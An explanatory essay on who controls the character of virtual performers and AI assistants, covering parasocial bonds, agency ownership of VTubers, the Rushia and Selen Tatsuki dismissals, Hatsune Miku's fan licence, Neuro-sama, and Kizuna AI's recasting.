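# Who controls the character of virtual performers and AI assistants, and what audiences expect of it

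## The parts of a persistent synthetic persona

A persistent synthetic persona is a named or recognisable character, made with animation, voice software or a language model, that audiences meet repeatedly and expect to be the same one each time. Examples include Hatsune Miku, a singing character who first appeared in 2007, the animated streamers known as VTubers, the companion in the Replika app, and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of these characters stay in public for years, and people grow attached to them before the voice changes, the manner becomes colder or the character disappears.

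Several parties supply different parts of a synthetic persona, and each can change its own part while the rest stay the same. Viewers may see the same face but hear someone else, and a user may open the same app, under the same name, and get replies from a different model. Explaining what changed and who changed it therefore takes longer than it does for a part in a play, where usually the theatre has recast the role or the actor is having a bad night.

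### Five parts

An audience first recognises a persona by its design and voice, which include the name, the drawn figure, the sound of the speech and the backstory. What the character says next depends mostly on a second part, the source of behaviour, which may be a human performer, a language model or the user.

A VTuber is a streamer or video maker who appears as an animated avatar. Most VTubers' behaviour comes from a human performer, called *nakanohito* ("the person inside") in Japanese, who voices and moves the avatar. *More Kawaii than a Real-Person Live Streamer* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, in which software captures the performer's facial movements and uses them to animate the avatar's expressions, while the performer reads and responds to viewers' comments. An AI VTuber has no performer, and a language model generates its speech.

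A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, so when given a question, it continues with an answer. This general training enables it to write in many different styles. Its developer then shapes its manner and values as an assistant through post-training, for instance by giving it sample conversations and rewarding the replies the developer prefers. A company can steer the model more quickly with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's conversation, such as an instruction to be brief or to play a patient tutor. New post-training alters the model itself, while a new system prompt leaves it unchanged and can take effect the same day. Anyone trying to trace a change needs to distinguish the two, although they can look alike to users.

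The third part is the controller, the company or person able to change, replace or retire the character. Retiring a character or model means withdrawing it from use. This definition depends on ability rather than legal ownership because licences and contracts can divide these powers in complicated ways. Independent VTubers are usually their own controllers. Agencies claim their VTubers as intellectual property, and Lu and colleagues report that the performers have limited say even over whether someone else takes over the avatar. In January 2020, agencies ran 94 of the 100 most followed VTubers on YouTube.

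The controller reaches the audience through a distribution platform, such as YouTube or Twitch for a streamer or an app store for a companion app. The platform's owner writes none of the character's lines but can remove a channel or refuse an app, so the controller has to keep the character within the platform's rules.

Finally, audiences add stories of their own. Wang's *VTubers as Animated Performances* describes Houshou Marine, a VTuber with more than 3.4 million subscribers. Her avatar is a 17-year-old who dreams of becoming a pirate, and her performer is over 30. The age gap has become a running joke with her viewers. Marine says she is in her second round of being 17, and she has also appeared as a 78-year-old Marine from a parallel world. Wang also describes AZKi, whom her agency first presented as a virtual diva. AZKi still sings, but she has also discovered a talent for a game of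 guessing places on Google Maps, and she acts mentally unstable when her fans ask for it. The company, the performer and the fans all changed her character, and no single decision accounts for the result.

Wang builds on a scheme by Nanba Yūki, who divides a VTuber into three "bodies": the person who performs, the fictional character, and the media persona that arises from the two together. The scheme explains well why viewers treat a VTuber as neither a cartoon nor simply the performer in costume. But it describes a performance and doesn't include the controller or the platform as separate parts. Without those two, it is often impossible to fully identify who made a change.

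### Five examples

Hatsune Miku's persona is mostly the work of her audience. Crypton Future Media released her in 2007 as a voice for Yamaha's singing software, Vocaloid, with a drawing of a 16-year-old girl. Users type in the songs, and musicians, animators and fans have built the rest. Wang says that audiences supply her character entirely, but this slightly overstates their role, since Crypton made the voice and the drawing and controls the official franchise.

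Kizuna AI introduced herself in a YouTube video in 2016 and gave VTubers their name. Her character was an advanced but naive artificial intelligence, though humans voiced her. Her company later used several performers for the same avatar. In *Even More Kawaii than Real-Person-Driven VTubers?*, Wei, He and Tyson (2025) attribute her downfall largely to this decision.

Neuro-sama is an actual AI rather than a human performer pretending to be one. Vedal, an independent British programmer, first built her in 2018 as a neural network that played the rhythm game *osu!*, and brought her back on Twitch in December 2022 as an AI VTuber. She did not get her first original avatar until May 2023, so her looks changed while the same developer continued to shape her behaviour. He sometimes works on her code during streams. By September 2025 her Twitch channel had 845,000 followers.

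Replika is a companion app made by Luka. Each user names the companion, chooses its appearance, and talks to it in private. A language model generates the replies, and Luka can change the model or the limits on its replies for all users at once.

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are general assistants that people use for code, letters and homework as well as for companionship. Each has a name and a recognisable manner but hardly any backstory. Each developer shapes that manner through post-training and system prompts, and has kept the same name across a succession of models.

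| Persona | Design and voice | Source of behaviour | Controller | Platform | Audience's additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatsune Miku | Crypton's drawing and voice software | Users who write songs and animate her | Crypton for the official character; users for their own works | Video sites, concerts | Songs, videos and most of her personality |
| Kizuna AI | Her company's avatar, a performer's voice | Human performers | Her company | YouTube | Fan works and shared jokes |
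| Neuro-sama | Avatar and synthetic voice chosen by Vedal | AI models, including a language model | Vedal | Twitch, YouTube | Stories that viewers build around her words |
| Replika | Luka's options, the user's choices | Language model, in response to one user | Luka | App stores, web | Each user's private history with the companion |
| ChatGPT, Claude | Name, writing style and optional voices from the company | Language model, steered by post-training and system prompt | OpenAI; Anthropic | The companies' own apps, other firms' products | Users' instructions, nicknames and expectations |

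Unlike the language-model characters, Kizuna AI has a human performer, who can refuse a change, resign over it or tell the public about it. For Neuro-sama, Replika and the assistants, the controller also chooses and adjusts the system that produces the behaviour, so it can change the character without a performer's cooperation. Users learn of a change if the controller announces it or if they notice it themselves.

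Persona drift is an unannounced change of character, within one conversation or from one version to the next. Identity discontinuity is a user's judgement that a changed character is no longer the same one. Either can occur without the other. A company may replace the whole model and few users will remark on it, or it may adjust the tone slightly, with full notice, and some users will feel that they are talking to an impostor. A revert option, the user's right to return to the character as it was before a change, would help in both situations, but only if the controller keeps the old version running.

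### Parasocial relationships and break-ups

Research on attachment to media figures long predates these characters. In 1956 Donald Horton and the sociologist R. Richard Wohl published "Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction", an essay on radio and television hosts and their audiences at home. Viewers responded to a host as though the two were face to face, although the host could not see or hear them. Horton and Wohl called this parasocial interaction. AURA Lab's short reference entry, *parasocial interaction*, notes that they based their work on observation of broadcast personalities and ran no experiment. The entry gives the example of a viewer who talks back to the nightly news anchor, misses the anchor when the anchor is on vacation, and may grieve when the anchor retires.

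That illustration combines two things that researchers now separate. Parasocial interaction happens during the programme, as when the viewer talks back to the screen. A parasocial relationship is a lasting, mostly one-sided bond that an audience member feels with a media figure. It continues when the set is off, as when the viewer misses the anchor. A viewer can have the interaction without the relationship, for example by laughing along with a host but forgetting him by the next day.

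Accounts differ on who first distinguished parasocial interaction from parasocial relationships. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, credits Horton and Wohl. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024), in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, place the distinction much later, reporting that researchers still used the two ideas largely interchangeably in the 1980s and worked out the difference from the 1990s on. The later date fits better with how the field measures them. Its most popular questionnaire, the PSI Scale, does not separate the two well, yet 86 of the 281 studies from 2016 to 2020 that Schramm and colleagues reviewed used it. A high score in such a study may reflect either a lasting bond or only absorption in a single programme.

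A parasocial break-up is the end of the bond, for example because an actor leaves, a character dies or a series ends. Gerace (2024), in *When TV neighbours become good friends*, surveyed 1,289 fans of the Australian soap opera *Neighbours* shortly after its 37-year run ended in July 2022. Fans grieved more if they felt more connected to the series or had a closer, more empathic bond with a favourite character. In an earlier study that Gerace describes, a stronger bond and greater loneliness both predicted more distress among students after the last episode of *Friends*. Viewers with stronger bonds were also more distressed when the Hollywood writers' strike of 2007–2008 temporarily stopped new episodes.

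Fans answered the *Neighbours* survey only once, soon after the finale, so it links grief with attachment but cannot show how long the grief lasts. There is little other research on break-ups. Only about 20 of the studies (7.1 per cent) in the review by Schramm and colleagues dealt with them.

After a television break-up, the viewer can also go back to old material. *People perceive parasocial relationships to be effective at fulfilling emotional needs* counts it as an advantage of such bonds that a person who has lost a celebrity or a fictional character can revive the relationship by rewatching, and that a media figure can never reject or permanently leave anyone. *Neighbours* fans have decades of episodes, while someone who has lost a chatbot has at most transcripts, which give no new answers. The protection against rejection is also missing when a character's controller can make it colder,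 or withdraw it, with an update.

### When the character answers back

Chatbots fit the parasocial concept only partly. *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media* describes a parasocial relationship as one that the performer cannot reciprocate, but a chatbot responds to what its user has just written. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) treats this ability to "talk back" as the key difference from older media figures, and says it makes users more likely to respond socially in turn. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate role-play with chatbots, concludes that replies fitted to the user can create an illusion of reciprocity and so may attract users more strongly than a one-way bond. Some users in that study reported missing real-life engagements to spend more time on the site.

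Researchers disagree about how much of the old theory still applies. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* cites a 2025 review by Liu that warns against applying the concept uncritically, because modern chatbots are more reciprocal and adaptive than anything Horton and Wohl had in view. The paper keeps the concept, arguing that people still grant social standing to something they know is not returning it in kind, however well it remembers and adapts. The bond with a chatbot is two-sided if reciprocity only requires a fitting reply, but a fluent reply is not enough to show reciprocity if the other party must also care about the relationship. Bonds with VTubers were already not entirely one-sided, since a performer who reads the chat aloud answers a few individual viewers among thousands.

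The other difference is privacy, which may matter more for a study of changing characters. The hosts Horton and Wohl described gave every household the same show. Marine's viewers all know the joke about her age, and if a new performer forgot it, they could point to the recordings. Nobody else has seen a Replika user's conversations. If the companion seems different, the user has no shared performance to compare it with, and other users can only say whether theirs has changed too.

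Many people could now have that experience. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup, with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, reported an online survey of young people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) puts the sample at more than 16,000, while *Исследование* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, gives 15,925. Of the respondents, 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent of the full sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI in these ways had friends.

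Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. Feelings about these companions also varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had one rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland, and in most countries a middling rating was the most common. The 33 per cent figure therefore measures use and is only weak evidence of devotion. It also doesn't show how many of these young people return to one particular character and so would notice if it changed.

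## Who can change or retire a virtual performer

Control over a virtual performer consists of six separate powers, which are to redesign the avatar, recast it with a new performer, license it for advertising, suspend it, retire it permanently, and keep or delete its old videos. A large agency usually holds all six. In other cases, performers, fans or a lone programmer hold some of them, depending mostly on who owns the drawings and who has the passwords.

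### Characters on loan from an agency

Cover, the Tokyo company behind the VTuber group hololive, said in its June 2025 annual securities report that it owns the intellectual property in its VTubers' characters. Cover plans and produces the characters, then lends each performer an avatar, motion-capture equipment and software, and the YouTube and X accounts. In a "Virtual YouTuber Master Agreement" with each performer, Cover commissions the streams, permits the performer to use its drawings and software, and agrees to pay them a percentage of what their work brings in.

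When Cover's loan of a character ends, the performer loses the face, name and channel. Until then, Cover lets each performer decide how to talk with viewers day to day, so the performer can change the character's manner a good deal without asking anyone. Cover decides whether to redesign the avatar, close the channel or delete the archive. Because it owns the character, it can also recast the role, though Activ8, the company behind Kizuna AI, met strong resistance when it used more than one performer to play her.

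Cover reported that a VTuber can appear on packaging and posters without any new work from the performer, and that such deals are often more profitable than ordinary influencer advertising. Merchandise and licensing together grew from 39.8 per cent of Cover's sales in the year to March 2021 to 60.6 per cent in the year to March 2025. The performer receives a share.

Sample clauses in Monolith Law Office's *Contract Document for Virtual YouTubers (VTubers) Affiliated with Agencies* indicate what a Japanese agency's lawyer would ask for. The performer may not use the stage name after leaving unless the agency agrees, only the agency may license merchandise, and the performer signs over the copyright in past and future works. The firm advises agencies to specify those works because Japan's Supreme Court held in 1997 that copyright protects drawings, videos and other works that embody a character,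 but not the abstract character itself. The identity of the person who plays the character can also count as confidential. An established performer may negotiate better terms.

A performer who objects has limited legal protection. Japanese employment law restricts dismissal, but Monolith reports that agencies more often use contracts for services, and courts have disagreed about how to classify exclusive talent contracts and so about when a party may end one. A character may also be retired when the performer leaves on good terms. In 2024, Cover and the performer of Hizaki Gamma, a member of its male group HOLOSTARS, agreed to end his contract. His YouTube channel was due to close by the end of August, according to Tan (2024), in *COVER Ends Contract With HOLOSTARS’ Hizaki Gamma*.

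### Uruha Rushia, 2022

Cover dismissed the performer behind Uruha Rushia, a necromancer character in hololive, when Rushia had over 1.5 million YouTube subscribers, Kotaku Australia reported. Rushia had also received more money in paid chat messages than any other VTuber. Shortly before the dismissal, viewers of one of her streams saw a message from a male singer, Mafumafu, on her screen. Some fans took it as evidence of a relationship and harassed her, according to Niche Gamer's *Hololive Terminates Contract of Uruha Rushia*.

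Cover announced the termination on 24 February 2022 and gave a different reason. It accused her of spreading "false information to third parties" and leaking information, "including communications regarding business matters" (quoted in Morrissy, 2022, *Cover Corp. Announces Termination of VTuber Uruha Rushia's Contract*). It also said she had damaged its reputation. Cover did not specify what she had leaked, according to Dexerto's *Hololive terminates Uruha Rushia’s contract for leaking private information*.

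Wei and colleagues nevertheless write that Cover terminated her primarily over revelations about her performer's personal life, "specifically having a boyfriend". That version replaces the company's stated reason with the fans' suspicion. The scandal and the dismissal may well be connected, for instance if she discussed company business with outsiders while trying to contain the scandal, but Cover did not say so in its announcement. The record supports only that Cover dismissed her for alleged leaks soon after a scandal about her private life.

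Dexerto reports that the performer responded publicly under a different name. The termination surprised fans. The earlier anger had come from a particular part of the audience. Ogiue Maniax's blog essay *Kizuna AI, Uruha Rushia, and the Search for Authenticity* suggests that the message broke the illusion for her most obsessive followers, who had embraced her role as a jealous, devoted wife. A VTuber who only uploaded edited clips would have been unlikely to have the same accident.

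Cover announced that it would close her channel and membership around the end of March, which meant deleting her videos, and promised refunds for her 2022 birthday merchandise. It had kept the archive of Kiryu Coco, another hololive character, after Coco left in July 2021, but her viewers could not make Cover keep hers.

Apart from the refunds, the company's accounts show no obvious cost. Cover's sales rose from 13.7 billion yen in the year to March 2022 to 20.5 billion the next year, and its net profit doubled. Growth that large could easily hide the loss of some of her paying fans, so the figures rule out only serious damage to the business as a whole.

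### Selen Tatsuki, 2024

ANYCOLOR, which runs the group Nijisanji, dismissed Selen Tatsuki from its English-language branch on 5 February 2024. She had debuted in July 2021, and she organised tournaments and art contests in addition to streaming. According to Anime Corner's *Selen Tatsuki, Top Nijisanji Talent, Terminated by Agency*, she posted a cover of the song "Last Cup of Coffee" on 25 December 2023, and management took it down the next day. Siliconera reported that ANYCOLOR accused her of then asking fans to upload the song themselves, in breach of her contract.

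ANYCOLOR's official reason was "multiple breaches of contract and misleading statements on social platforms", as quoted by Anime News Network (2024). The company also said it had warned her in May 2023, after posts in which she allegedly blamed its mismanagement for her rule-breaking.

Less is known about her side. Siliconera reports that after the song was removed, she wrote that she was in hospital. The public learned part of her case through ANYCOLOR, whose later statement, reproduced by Siliconera, said that she and her lawyer had accused other performers at the agency of being "involved" and intended to hold the company legally to account.

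ANYCOLOR closed her paid memberships, made her social media accounts private and began to wind down her merchandise. It kept the option to release goods already produced in 2023, so it could still earn a little from the character after the performer had left. But the performer had another identity, Dokibird, and resumed streaming under it on 7 February, two days after the dismissal, according to a timeline by Siliconera. Angry fans could follow the same performer there without waiting for the agency to reverse its decision.

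Dot Esports described the backlash as intense, and ANYCOLOR made it worse by telling investors that the financial effect of the dismissal would be "negligible". Within days its chief executive, Riku Tazumi, apologised on video for the word, admitting it had made the company sound as if it did not value its performers' work. "Without a doubt Selen was integral to the growth of NIJISANJI EN," he said, according to the transcript published by ITmedia. Three of her former colleagues appeared in another video on the company's behalf and said they had seen legal documents from her side. Dot Esports' *Selen Tatsuki situation worsens as NIJISANJI EN doubles down* reports that their video set off fresh anger just as the affair was dying down.

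Selen's dismissal also hurt people who had nothing to do with the decision. HYTE, a computer-hardware brand, ended its Nijisanji projects on 7 February and cancelled a collection with designs of three other characters, according to UnGeek's *HYTE cancels its collaboration with Nijisanji after Selen termination* (2024). Four more performers announced breaks on the day of the dismissal, according to Siliconera's *Nijisanji Vtubers Rosemi Lovelock, Alban Knox, Ike Eveland, Victoria Brightshield Take Breaks*.

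Fans have also pointed to Anycolor's share price. Niche Gamer's *Anycolor stocks continue to fall after terminating Selen Tatsuki* describes a decline from 3,850 yen, the price on the day the company announced the termination. The largest drop came more than five weeks later, when the shares fell 22 per cent between 14 and 15 March, from 3,140 yen to 2,451. Siliconera connects that drop with the company's quarterly results. Investors were reacting to everything in those results, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to one dismissal. The loss of the HYTE contract was smaller but much more clearly linked to the dismissal.

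### Performers who own their characters

VShojo, an agency that collapsed in July 2025, promised that performers, rather than the agency, would own their characters. "We also wanted talent to own their IP," its chief executive, Justin Ignacio, wrote in the closing statement, which Iikura-Gross reproduces in *VShojo Releases Statement Following Talent Exodus*. A performer who owns the character can redesign it, refuse to let anyone else play it, and take it elsewhere. The agency cannot retire the character, even if it drops the performer as a client.

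VShojo's public terms were less generous than this sounds. Its *Legal Stuff* page, for fans who wanted to make their own videos or drawings, referred to "our IP". VShojo issued the permissions itself and could withdraw them "for any reason, petty or not, or even no reason". The page doesn't disprove Ignacio's claim, because a company can manage rights on a performer's behalf, but it does mean that fans had to deal with VShojo, whoever owned the character.

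The crisis began when Ironmouse, the agency's most successful performer, announced that she was leaving. She accused VShojo of failing to pay her and of not handing over more than half a million dollars she had raised for the Immune Deficiency Foundation, according to Anime Trending's *VShojo to Shut Down Following $500k of Missing Charity Money* (2025). Twelve of the agency's 13 creators announced within days that they were leaving, according to Anime Corner, and the last soon followed. Ignacio admitted that the company had run out of money after raising about $11 million, and that it had spent funds he later learned were meant for charity. International Business Times UK's *VShojo Shuts Down* quotes another performer, kson, publicly asking him why he had told the Japanese branch a week earlier that everything was fine.

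In April 2026 the fan database Bacharu listed Apricot, Henya the Genius, Zentreya and many other former VShojo characters as active, mostly as independents. Because these performers owned their characters, they could continue as them after the company closed, whereas Selen's performer kept her audience's goodwill but lost her name.

Owning their characters did not protect the performers' pay or let them see the company's accounts. VShojo still handled money on their behalf, and they learned late about its financial condition. Apricot said the company announced its closure before she could finish ending her contract. Ignacio blamed the failure partly on revenue too low to sustain the company's model. One badly managed company is poor evidence about that model, but an agency has less reason to invest in a character it cannot keep.

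### Hatsune Miku and the Piapro licence

Crypton gives away some of the powers that Cover keeps. Its legal officer, Hishiyama, explained why in a 2014 talk on the origins of the Piapro Character License. Crypton had supplied only one illustration of Miku and a few details such as her height and weight, and it deliberately avoided manga or anime that would fix her personality. Japanese rights holders usually tolerate fan works without formally allowing them. Crypton thought it would be insincere to say nothing to fans who had practically made the character, and it could not answer every request individually.

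Crypton published the licence for its characters in 2009. Article 3 permits anyone to create, copy, perform and distribute derivative works of the characters, and to use the characters' names in titles. The user may not make a profit or take any payment, and may not insult anyone or harm the reputation of Crypton or another creator. Fans who sell small runs at cost can register them through a separate system called Piapro Link. Any use by a company counts as commercial and needs an ordinary contract.

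Crypton later added a Creative Commons licence, a standard public licence, for people outside Japan. It covers non-commercial use of Crypton's original illustrations. Crypton Future Media's *For Creators* explains that users may choose either this licence or the earlier one. Crypton forbids users to "distort, mutilate, modify or take other derogatory action" in ways "prejudicial to Crypton's honor or reputation", and gives very violent or sexual contexts as examples.

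Anyone may therefore redesign the character, as long as they don't mistake their version for the official one or sell it. Recasting hardly applies to her, because users write what she sings. Crypton keeps the merchandising rights and controls her use in advertising. Creative Commons mentions that she has appeared in television commercials for Toyota and Google Chrome. Hishiyama said that Crypton's merchandise would as a rule use work by creators who had become popular online, so some fan designs become official merchandise.

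Nobody can retire Hatsune Miku completely or delete all the existing works that feature her. Crypton Future Media tells users that songs, videos and adapted drawings belong to their makers, and that others need the makers' permission to reuse them. Crypton would have no claim to those works even if it stopped selling her voice software. It has more control over the voice itself, because the *HATSUNE MIKU V6 END USER LICENSE AGREEMENT* lets Crypton and its co-licensor, Yamaha, change the terms. New terms take effect once the companies have given notice and the user either agrees or keeps using the product.

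The licence also limits Crypton. A company that permits nothing can refuse requests without explanation, but Hishiyama said that because Crypton has published rules, it must give reasons for each refusal and keep them consistent with those rules. He made only modest claims for the licence's benefits, saying that fans would probably have kept making their works without it and that its effect was extremely hard to measure.

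### One developer and Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama streams on Twitch under the username of her developer, Vedal (vedal987). He can give her a new avatar, change the models behind her speech, turn down a sponsor or switch her off. He can also copy her, which no agency can do with a human performer. In March 2023 he introduced a clone, Evil Neuro, so that Neuro-sama could talk to a copy of herself. The clone gradually acquired her own voice and a more menacing, melancholic personality, while the original continued alongside her.

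Neuro-sama has no human performer who could take her voice to another channel and leave Vedal with only the avatar. Her viewers can stop paying, other VTubers can decline to appear with her, and Twitch can suspend the channel. The money at stake is considerable. Wei and colleagues report 84,904 gifted subscriptions during a fundraising marathon around New Year 2025. Her viewers worry about Vedal's wellbeing much as hololive's viewers worry about a performer's. They have some reason to, because she depends entirely on one programmer.

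| Power | Agency owns (hololive, Nijisanji) | Performer owns (VShojo's stated model) | Public licence (Hatsune Miku) | One developer (Neuro-sama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign | Agency | Performer | Crypton for the official design; anyone for a non-commercial version | Vedal |
| Recast | Agency, at the risk of losing the audience | Performer | No performer to replace; users write the songs | Vedal, by changing the model or voice |
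| License for advertising | Agency, which pays the performer a share | Performer, with the agency arranging deals | Crypton | Vedal |
| Silence | Agency, through the accounts; the performer can also stop | Performer | Nobody completely | Vedal; Twitch can suspend the channel |
| End | Agency | Performer | Crypton for official products only | Vedal |
| Keep or delete the archive | Agency | Performer, if the accounts are in the performer's name | Each creator, for their own works | Vedal, within the platforms' rules |

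### What holds a controller back

Contracts restrain agencies less than they restrain performers. An agency must pay its performers their share of revenue and respect any notice terms they negotiated, but viewers who paid for memberships are not parties to the contract. Rushia's fans got refunds for birthday goods but had no say in what happened to three years of videos. Of the companies discussed here, Crypton has made the strongest commitment to the public, but that commitment covers what users may make and doesn't include a promise to keep the official Miku as she is.

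The performer's ability to leave is a stronger restraint. Cover keeps the avatar, but the avatar cannot talk to an audience without a performer. In its 2025 securities report, Cover warns that a scandal, illness or loss of support could reduce the value of a character and its merchandise, though it does not expect this to happen often with any individual performer. Its main protection is having many performers. With 89 VTubers in March 2025, Cover could lose one more easily than Vedal could lose Neuro-sama. The growth of licensing also helps, because a character can appear on products such as biscuit packets without a live performance.

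Platforms have power over even the largest agency, Cover. Google accounted for 16.8 per cent of Cover's sales in the year to March 2025, and the company lists its dependence on YouTube and similar services among its risks.

Paying fans can leave too, although the 2026 figures don't show clearly how often they do. In its May 2026 business plan, Cover reported 84 VTubers with a total of 95.0 million channel subscriptions, down from 89 with 97.1 million in March 2025. The total includes only VTubers still with the company, so when one leaves, the whole channel drops out of the count even if all its subscribers still follow hololive. Cover's sales still rose by 13.7 per cent, to 49.3 billion yen, in the year to March 2026. Quartr's *COVER (5253) Q4 2026 earnings summary* (2026), an investor site's digest, reports declines in streaming and online shopping "due to talent and community changes",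 which could mean departures, quieter schedules or bored fans.

Cover's sales fell short of its forecast of 52.5 billion yen. In a May 2026 notice explaining the shortfall, the company reported a 3.2 billion yen write-off on Holoearth, a virtual world it had been building, and promised to move resources back to supporting its performers' work.

A bad reputation hurts an agency mostly through its performers, sponsors and sales. ANYCOLOR had the power to remove Selen, but it still had to apologise, postpone a game event and do without a sponsor. Public anger was effective there because her performer was streaming again within two days and the sponsor, HYTE, had a contract it could cancel. Rushia's dismissal shows that a growing agency can withstand a lot of public anger when neither its sales nor its other characters visibly suffer.

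## Kizuna AI: one character given several performers

Activ8, which owned Kizuna AI, began giving her extra voices in 2019. Many fans thought the new voices were replacing the original. About 100,000 people left her Chinese channel in just over a week, and by the following summer the company had redrawn the two new Japanese-speaking versions and moved them to their own channel. Even so, Kizuna AI returned from a long break in 2025 with her original voice and reached her tenth anniversary in December 2026.

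### Four versions of Kizuna AI

During the dispute, Osaka, Activ8's founder and chief executive, described Kizuna AI's origins in an open letter to fans, *致Kizuna AI粉丝们的一封信*. He started the project in March 2016, founded the company that September, and commissioned the drawing and the 3D model. He then found the performer, whom Activ8 calls a "voice model". Kizuna AI's first video appeared on 1 December 2016.

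Activ8 did not name the performer. She was Nozomi Kasuga, a voice actress with only a minor career in television anime until then. Most of her videos as Kizuna AI were short, edited comic pieces rather than live streams. The channel had two million subscribers by July 2018, according to Kizuna AI's official *Biography*.

On 25 May 2019 Activ8 posted the first of ten short videos called "Kizuna AI's Everyday". *Performing Virtual YouTubers* (Suan, 2021), the most detailed study of the case, dates the series to March. May is almost certainly right, since Morrissy's news report from that August, *Chinese Kizuna Ai Fans Revolt Amid Rumors*, gives the exact day, and Osaka's letter also gives May.

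In the first video Kizuna AI introduces three copies of herself, and Kasuga seems to voice all four. The copies then wonder whether several Kizuna AIs are still one character. They find that they share some catchphrases, her cuteness and, above all, her ribbon. By the seventh video they have decided that she needs more "diversity" to connect with more people. One copy speaks in a new voice in the ninth video, and another in the tenth. At the end, the last copy is frozen on screen, still "installing" her new voice.

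At a birthday event on 30 June, Activ8 introduced a Chinese-speaking version with her own costume. The two new Japanese-speaking versions still had Kizuna AI's usual face and clothes. Morrissy counted the Chinese speaker as the fifth Kizuna AI, while Osaka and the official history count only four. Fans later called the original Ai-chan, the new Japanese speakers Love-chan and Aipii, and the Chinese speaker Ai-Ge.

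Osaka's letter offers a philosophical reason for giving Kizuna AI several performers. He had come across the idea of the *bunjin*, or "divided person", in December 2015, before the character existed. According to this idea, nobody has one true self. Other people draw different selves out of us, such as one with children and another on formal occasions, and all of them are equally real. He suggested that Ai-Ge might be the self that wanted to talk to Chinese fans in its own words. He also hoped that if people accepted a digital being as alive, she could live forever and keep charming audiences.

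The letter shouldn't be dismissed as an excuse made up after the event, because the videos had raised the same questions since May. A character who is meant to live forever will also need a second performer eventually. But the argument has a gap, because the self that plays with children and the self that attends a formal dinner share a body and a memory, whereas Love-chan and Ai-chan were played by different women. Osaka's idea fits the Black-Ai variant much better, because Kasuga herself also played this blunt, haughty Kizuna AI, who wore black clothes, moved slowly and looked bored.

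Activ8 had financial reasons too. Sixth Tone reports that investors were pressing the company to increase the character's income quickly. Morrissy's *Kizuna Ai Insists Her Voice Actor Was Never Changed in Recent Video* reports that Activ8 ran a deficit of 675 million yen in 2019. Four performers can make more videos and commercials than one. Some fans guessed more charitably that Kasuga was exhausted and the company wanted to lighten her load.

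### The summer of 2019

Kasuga's version appeared less often after the others arrived. At the end of July, a commercial for Santen featured one of the new voices instead of hers. According to ailog's fan-kept record, *The First Three Months*, the videos with her version that summer looked old, as if Activ8 were releasing material recorded before the end of June. Some viewers concluded that Activ8 was trying to hide her departure.

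They had a recent example to worry about in Game Club Project, another VTuber group. In April 2019 four performers from the group accused the company that ran it of overwork and sexual harassment. The company replaced all four, then said in July that its characters had never been VTubers, only "Character YouTubers". According to ailog, the group's videos then received more dislikes than likes on average until the group dissolved in February 2021.

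On 6 August two videos on Kizuna AI's channel showed the character with an expression of sexual arousal familiar from pornographic manga. Fans called it disrespectful to the original character. Her channel on Bilibili, a Chinese video site, then fell from just under one million subscribers to just over 900,000. Suan writes that Activ8 censored critical comments, and that this made people angrier. Morrissy reported at the time that on Bilibili's video about the dispute, any comment containing the company's name or its abbreviation, A8, became invisible to other users.

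The dates suggest that the new voices alone did not drive viewers away. The Bilibili channel peaked on 6 August, ten weeks after the first video in the series and more than a month after Ai-Ge's debut. Chinese viewers tolerated the extra versions, or at least did not leave in large numbers, until the sexualised videos appeared and the rumour spread that Activ8 was phasing Kasuga out. A version who spoke their own language did not placate them. Many seem to have come back later, since Suan's 2021 chapter gives the channel one million subscribers, though that figure may be rounded.

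Activ8 was slow to address the rumour. A statement on Bilibili on 8 August said that the company recorded and scheduled its videos in advance, but it did not mention the future of the original voice. Aipii told viewers that Ai-chan was busy preparing for Summer Sonic, a music festival later that month. Osaka then admitted in a letter that company policy had put the new voices at the centre of the videos so that fans could get to know them, while the original concentrated on music, but denied that the original was stopping. Some readers thought the letter announced a permanent change, according to ailog, even though Kasuga's Kizuna AI returned in a live stream the same day.

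### Two kinds of acting

Suan's chapter explains how Activ8 could have several people perform one character, and why viewers could tell. It distinguishes embodied acting from figurative acting. In embodied acting, the character seems to have an inner life that shows in small, individual details such as a way of walking, the speed of a gesture or the texture of a voice. Stage actors trained in Stanislavski's system use embodied acting, as did Disney's animators from the 1930s.

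Figurative acting uses a stock of conventional signs. An anime character smiles with arched eyes and shows shock with tiny pupils, and her eyes turn into > and < when something hurts. These signs are not specific to any one character. Audiences understand them because they have seen them before, so each performer has to stay close to earlier examples.

Kizuna AI combines the two. Animators draw her expressions in advance, and software reads the performer's face and selects one. Any performer who smiles at the camera produces the same smile on Kizuna AI, which makes recasting possible. But motion capture and the microphone still transmit much of what is individual about the performer. Viewers notice a new performer because the character sounds different and moves a little differently, even though her face is identical.

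Suan gives the example of a 2020 live stream in which a viewer asked Kizuna AI to wash his hands for him. Kasuga told him in a playfully scolding voice to wash his own, then returned to the cute voice and explained why handwashing was important. Kasuga supplied the timing and the joke herself, though software could supply the face.

The two kinds of acting also overlap. Kasuga's high voice belonged to a recognisable anime type, and she borrowed some of her gestures from Japanese television celebrities and pop idols. Her successors copied her personal habits as if they were a set of conventions. Love-chan stood like Ai-chan, leaning slightly forward with her hands out, but a flick of the hair showed that she was a different performer. Suan found Love-chan's cheerfulness a bit forced, as though she were aware of playing a part, and thought that none of the new versions had the original's impact.

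That is an informed critic's judgement, and Suan admits the difference is hard to pin down. He and the fans knew which performer was the original. Nobody seems to have asked viewers who didn't know the story which voice they preferred, so it is unclear how much of the forced quality was in the performance and how much came from knowing that Love-chan was the newcomer.

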